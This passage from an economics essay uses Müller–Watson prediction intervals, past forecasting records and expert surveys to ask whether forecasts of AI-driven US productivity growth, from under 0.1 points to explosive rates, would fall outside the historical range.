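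Gains also shrink when measured across a whole organisation instead of a single task. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) stresses that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but still estimates that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. The company's models, meanwhile, improved about twice as fast.

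AI's effect on the whole economy also depends on how many firms use it and how much of their work it covers. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to American productivity growth, near the low end of the estimate from working hours. If AI progress doubled in pace and that contribution doubled with it, productivity growth would rise from 2.2 to 2.5 percent. With quarterly noise of 2.5 points, an even chance of detecting that change would require more than 60 years of data.

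## Forecasts of AI-driven growth compared with past growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on American productivity growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to rates that would double output every few years. We need to compare periods of equal length to see which forecasts would take growth outside its historical range, but the United States has fewer than eight separate decades of quarterly productivity data. A prediction interval makes fuller use of this short record by combining average past growth with an estimate of how much the average over a future period is likely to differ from it.

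### Prediction intervals for the next 10 and 25 years

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, replace about 270 quarterly growth rates, from 1947 to 2014, with 13 numbers. One is the overall average. The other 12 measure slow waves in the data:

$$X_j\approx\frac{\sqrt2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\left(\frac{j\pi(t-\tfrac12)}{T}\right)g_t,\qquad j=1,\dots,12$$

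where $T$ is the number of quarters and $g_t$ is growth in quarter $t$. The fastest wave takes about 11 years to complete a cycle. The authors discard anything faster because movements within a few years reveal little about growth over decades.

If growth varies around a fixed average $\bar g$, the interval for average growth over the next $h$ quarters is

$$\bar g\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac1T+\frac1h},\qquad s^2=\frac{T}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}X_j^2$$

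Here $s$ measures the noise that matters over long periods, and $t$ is about 1.78 for a 90 percent interval. The square root is the same as in the earlier formula for the gap between two averages, with the future as the second period.

Müller and Watson apply this formula to an imaginary forecast made in 1946. American GDP per person had grown by an average of 1.86 percent a year since 1901, with a very large $s$ of 8.5 points. The 67 percent interval for average annual growth over the next 46 years runs from 0.1 to 3.7 percent. Actual growth averaged 2.1 percent. With the much smaller $s$ of the postwar years, the interval would have run from 1.3 to 2.4 percent.

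According to the formula, the interval gets narrower as the horizon gets longer, because good and bad years cancel out. A drifting trend works against this. If the trend takes a random step each year with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and yearly noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then average growth over $h$ years varies around today's trend with a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{h}+\frac{\tau^2h}{3}$$

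As the horizon lengthens, yearly noise adds less to the variance of average growth and drift adds more. With yearly noise of 1.25 points and no drift, the standard deviation of average growth falls from 0.40 points over 10 years to 0.25 over 25. Adding drift of 0.2 points a year makes it rise from 0.54 to 0.63 instead.

Thirteen numbers are too few to measure the drift well. Müller and Watson describe the drift with a parameter $d$, which is 0 if the trend is fixed and 1 if growth has a unit root. A negative $d$ means that output tends back towards a trend line. For GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 fit reasonably well, so they average over values from −0.4 to 1, giving more weight to those that fit better. The table shows the resulting intervals, in percent a year.

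| Series | 10 years, 67% | 10 years, 90% | 25 years, 67% | 25 years, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 0.8 to 2.6 | 0.0 to 3.2 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 0.0 to 3.0 |
| TFP | 0.3 to 1.8 | −0.3 to 2.4 | 0.5 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.3 |
| GDP per person | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| GDP per person, data from 1901 | 0.2 to 4.5 | −1.4 to 6.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 | −0.1 to 4.3 |

The 90 percent interval for growth in output per hour is almost as wide over 25 years as over 10. A more cautious version of the interval, which should hold under a wider range of drift patterns, has an upper limit of 3.4 percent over 10 years and 3.1 percent over 25.

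These intervals already allow for regime changes of the kind seen since the war. Müller and Watson simulated series resembling American productivity in which the trend jumped once a decade on average. With the larger jumps, the 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 85 percent of the time, and a more cautious version of the intervals contained it 90 percent of the time. Productivity growth can therefore double from 1.5 to 3 percent and stay inside the ten-year interval, because a shift in the trend to that rate is plausible given past growth.

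*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested the method on 136 series of real data, each covering about 150 years, including productivity growth in 18 countries. Lunsford and West found it reasonably accurate at horizons of 10 and 25 years for series whose growth does not drift much. None of the six methods they tried was accurate at 50 years.

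### Past forecasts by statisticians and technologists

A forecast interval can be accurate on average and still help little in predicting a particular boom. In *Predicting Medium-Term TFP Growth in the United States*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted a drifting trend to the previous 20 or 25 years of business-sector TFP, as a forecaster might, and compared its forecasts with actual growth over the following ten years.

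In the 1990s these forecasts fell as low as 0.5 percent a year, but TFP growth then averaged about 2.0 percent over the decade that included the computer boom. The 1.5-point error is about twice what we should expect from noise and uncertainty about the trend combined. The same method also missed the slowdowns of the 1970s and 2000s. Official forecasters did little better with the slowdown of the 2000s. The Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year forecast of TFP growth from 1.2 percent in 2002 to a peak of 1.5 percent in August 2006, about two years after the boom had ended.

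People who forecast from technology have also made large mistakes. In 1939 the economist Alvin Hansen said full recovery had to wait for great new industries and techniques that were not yet available. From then through the 1960s, total factor productivity (TFP) grew faster than at any other time in American history. In January 2000 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested that the country might be experiencing a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation, but the acceleration lasted only a few more years.

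More recent predictions are just as far apart. Crafts and Mills calculate that Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2014 book on the "second machine age" implied TFP growth of over 2 percent a year, while Gordon's 2016 forecast implied about 0.4 percent. Ten-year averages over the previous half-century ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 percent, so the two forecasts are roughly at the ends of the historical range. Crafts and Mills conclude that slow recent growth is no reason to dismiss the optimists. That is fair, but the poor record of statistical forecasts doesn't make technological forecasts reliable.

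### What AI might add over ten years

Most economists who estimate AI's effect start from individual tasks. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the share of work AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. Cutting costs by 14 percent on 5 percent of the economy's work would raise TFP by 0.7 percent, or 0.07 points a year over a decade. Cutting costs by a third on a third of all work would raise it by 11 percent, or about 1.1 points a year.

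Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to have a smaller effect on growth than some other forecasters do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that most of the tasks AI can currently affect are worth little, hard to automate reliably, or both. The paper also reports higher estimates from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and from the OECD, which expects it to add 0.4 to 1.3 points to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries.

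The 1.1-point example matches a TFP estimate that Anthropic published in November 2025. *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), by the Canadian bank BMO, reports that Anthropic estimated its current generation of AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in high estimates. BMO puts most private-sector estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 points and reports that the CBO expects an extra 0.1 points of TFP growth.

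To compare these forecasts, we convert TFP growth into growth in output per hour. Higher TFP makes investment more worthwhile, so output per hour eventually grows about 1.4 times as much as TFP if capital's share of income is 0.3. In the next table, we add each forecast's AI effect to two possible trends without further AI gains: 1.5 percent, the 2007–2019 average, and 2.2 percent, the average since 2019. Using the second trend may count some of AI's effect twice.

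| Source of extra growth | Extra growth in output per hour (points a year) | Total from a 1.5% trend | Total from a 2.2% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; CBO | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Most private-sector estimates | 0.1–0.3 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.3–2.5 |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 1.9–2.8 | 2.6–3.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7–1.9 | 2.2–3.4 | 2.9–4.1 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.0–1.2 | 2.5–2.7 | 3.2–3.4 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

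The smallest effects would be undetectable in the aggregate figures. With quarterly noise of 2.5 points, an even chance of detecting an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would require about 600 years of data.

From the lower trend, Anthropic's revised estimate would bring growth close to the rate of about 3 percent seen in the postwar decades and the computer boom. Only its original estimate and the top of Aghion and Bunel's range would double growth. Both would put growth just above the 90 percent interval, close to the cautious limit of 3.4 percent and only slightly above the 1995–2004 average of 3.2 percent. From the higher trend, the original Anthropic estimate would raise growth to 4 percent for a decade, clearly outside the interval.

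An extra 1.8 percentage points of annual growth would also be large for a single technology. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, estimates that past general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to annual growth for a decade or two. He adds that no technology has raised economy-wide growth by the 5 to 10 points a year that some AI enthusiasts expect.

### Surveys of growth up to 2050

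Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast GDP growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Respondents gave an overall forecast and one for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The survey ended in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect the AI progress reported later that year.

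The table averages each group's median growth rates for the two periods, then subtracts an assumed 0.5 percent a year for population growth so the results can be compared with the 25-year intervals.

| Forecast | GDP growth, 2025–2029 (%) | GDP growth, 2045–2049 (%) | Average growth per person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
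| Superforecasters, rapid scenario | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The economists' overall forecast is for ordinary growth. Even their rapid scenario falls just inside the postwar 90 percent interval, which has an upper bound of 3.0 percent, although slower population growth could push it above that. The AI experts' forecast is far above the postwar interval but inside the one based on data since 1901, which has an upper bound of 4.3 percent. Because the longer record includes the Depression and the Second World War, that interval is wide enough to include even a doubling of growth per person for 25 years.

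The rapid scenario looks more unusual when measured by productivity. Economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. This would reduce labour supply by about 0.5 percent a year, cancelling the assumed population growth. If hours per worker stay the same, output per hour would grow as fast as GDP, at about 3.4 percent a year. The United States has not sustained that rate for 25 years, and it is above even the cautious interval. Growth in income per person would look less exceptional than growth in productivity because a smaller share of adults would be working.

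A later survey points to faster growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median expert forecast of 5 percent GDP growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. These economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. If growth rose steadily from that rate to 5 percent in 2050, it would average about 3.5 percent over the period. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent in 2050. The same institute helped run both surveys, so they are not fully independent.

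### Growth of 10 to 30 percent a year

Some researchers consider much faster growth possible. Davidson's 2021 study examined whether AI could push growth in world output above 30 percent a year by 2100. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, saw roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

At 10 percent a year, output grows 2.6-fold in a decade and almost 11-fold in 25 years. At 30 percent, it grows about 14-fold in a decade and about 700-fold in 25 years. China's output grew by close to 10 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, but China was catching up with richer countries. American output grew by more than 10 percent a year at the height of mobilisation for the Second World War, but only for a few years. No economy at the technological frontier has sustained 10 percent growth for a decade.

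Prediction intervals are of little use for judging how likely a technology is to raise growth to 10 percent for decades. Müller and Watson's theory assumes that no single shock accounts for much of the variation in growth, and such a technology would break that assumption. Its likelihood therefore has to be judged by how plausible the economic mechanism is.

### The case that bottlenecks limit growth

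Charles Jones, who found that American growth was very steady between 1880 and 1987, is among the economists who doubt that AI will easily change this pattern. The trend already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers, so a new technology may only sustain it.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that AI will raise growth only if it adds more than growth loses as the effects of earlier computing, including older forms of AI, fade.

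The second argument concerns tasks that AI cannot speed up. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

| Share of work AI speeds up | Output per hour if 10 times as fast | Output per hour if instant | Added growth over a decade if instant (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
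| 20% | 1.2-fold | 1.25-fold | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold | 23.0 |

If people keep doing half the work at their old speed, AI can at most double output per hour, however good it becomes at the other half. Each improvement in AI then adds less to output, and the remaining human tasks take up a growing share of costs. The opposite happened with cotton in Britain, whose share of the economy grew as output expanded. This limit assumes that the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, which is extreme because people can buy more of whatever AI makes cheap. But any essential task that stays slow will limit growth to some extent.

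### The case that full automation removes the limit

Supporters of the explosive-growth view can accept the same formula, because the cap rises without limit as the share of work left to people approaches zero. Earlier technologies automated only some tasks, so past growth would be a poor guide to the effects of an AI that could do all of them.

If machines can replace workers completely, the economy can expand its workforce by building more machines. Growth is then roughly

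$$g=\frac{i}{v}-\delta$$

where $i$ is the share of output invested, $v$ is the value of machines needed to produce one unit of yearly output, and $\delta$ is the share of machines that wear out each year. With $i=0.25$, $v=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, growth is only 3.3 percent. If machines become so productive that $v$ falls to 1, growth rises to 20 percent. Replacing workers is therefore not enough for explosive growth, because the machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce.

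Automated research could make new ideas easier to find. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, automation restores the feedback behind hyperbolic growth, with machines taking the place of a growing population.

Baily and colleagues find some evidence for the research part of this argument by comparing three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept leading to new products and ways of organising factories. The microscope made research itself more efficient. They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. But the microscope did not cause explosive growth, and making scientists more productive is different from replacing them.

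Even if AI could do all the work, regulation or shortages of energy or chips might slow its spread. This helps explain why experts who assume the same AI capabilities forecast such different growth. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth comes mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how quickly AI will improve, so stronger models alone will not settle it.

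### What each side expects in the next few years

For 2025–2029, the median economist and the median AI expert both forecast GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. In the rapid scenario, their forecasts differ by 0.4 percentage points. If GDP growth is about as noisy as productivity growth, its five-year average has a standard error of about 0.56 points, so growth through 2029 will provide little evidence about which group was right.

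The two sides expect different patterns in total growth and its components. If bottlenecks dominate, productivity should rise quickly in the work that AI does well, while prices there fall and spending shifts towards work that still needs people. The boost to total growth should level off even as AI keeps improving. If automation is removing the bottlenecks, growth should keep rising as machines take over the remaining tasks. Investment should take a larger share of output and wages a smaller one, and research should speed up without a matching increase in the number of scientists.

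Growth of 10 percent would be visible almost at once, since a single year at that rate would exceed the current trend by about six times the usual yearly variation. But ordinary growth until 2030 would not refute the explosive-growth view, because most of the acceleration would come when people had very little work left to do. In the fixed-proportions example, raising the automated share of work from 50 to 60 percent raises the cap on output per hour by only a quarter, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent doubles the cap.
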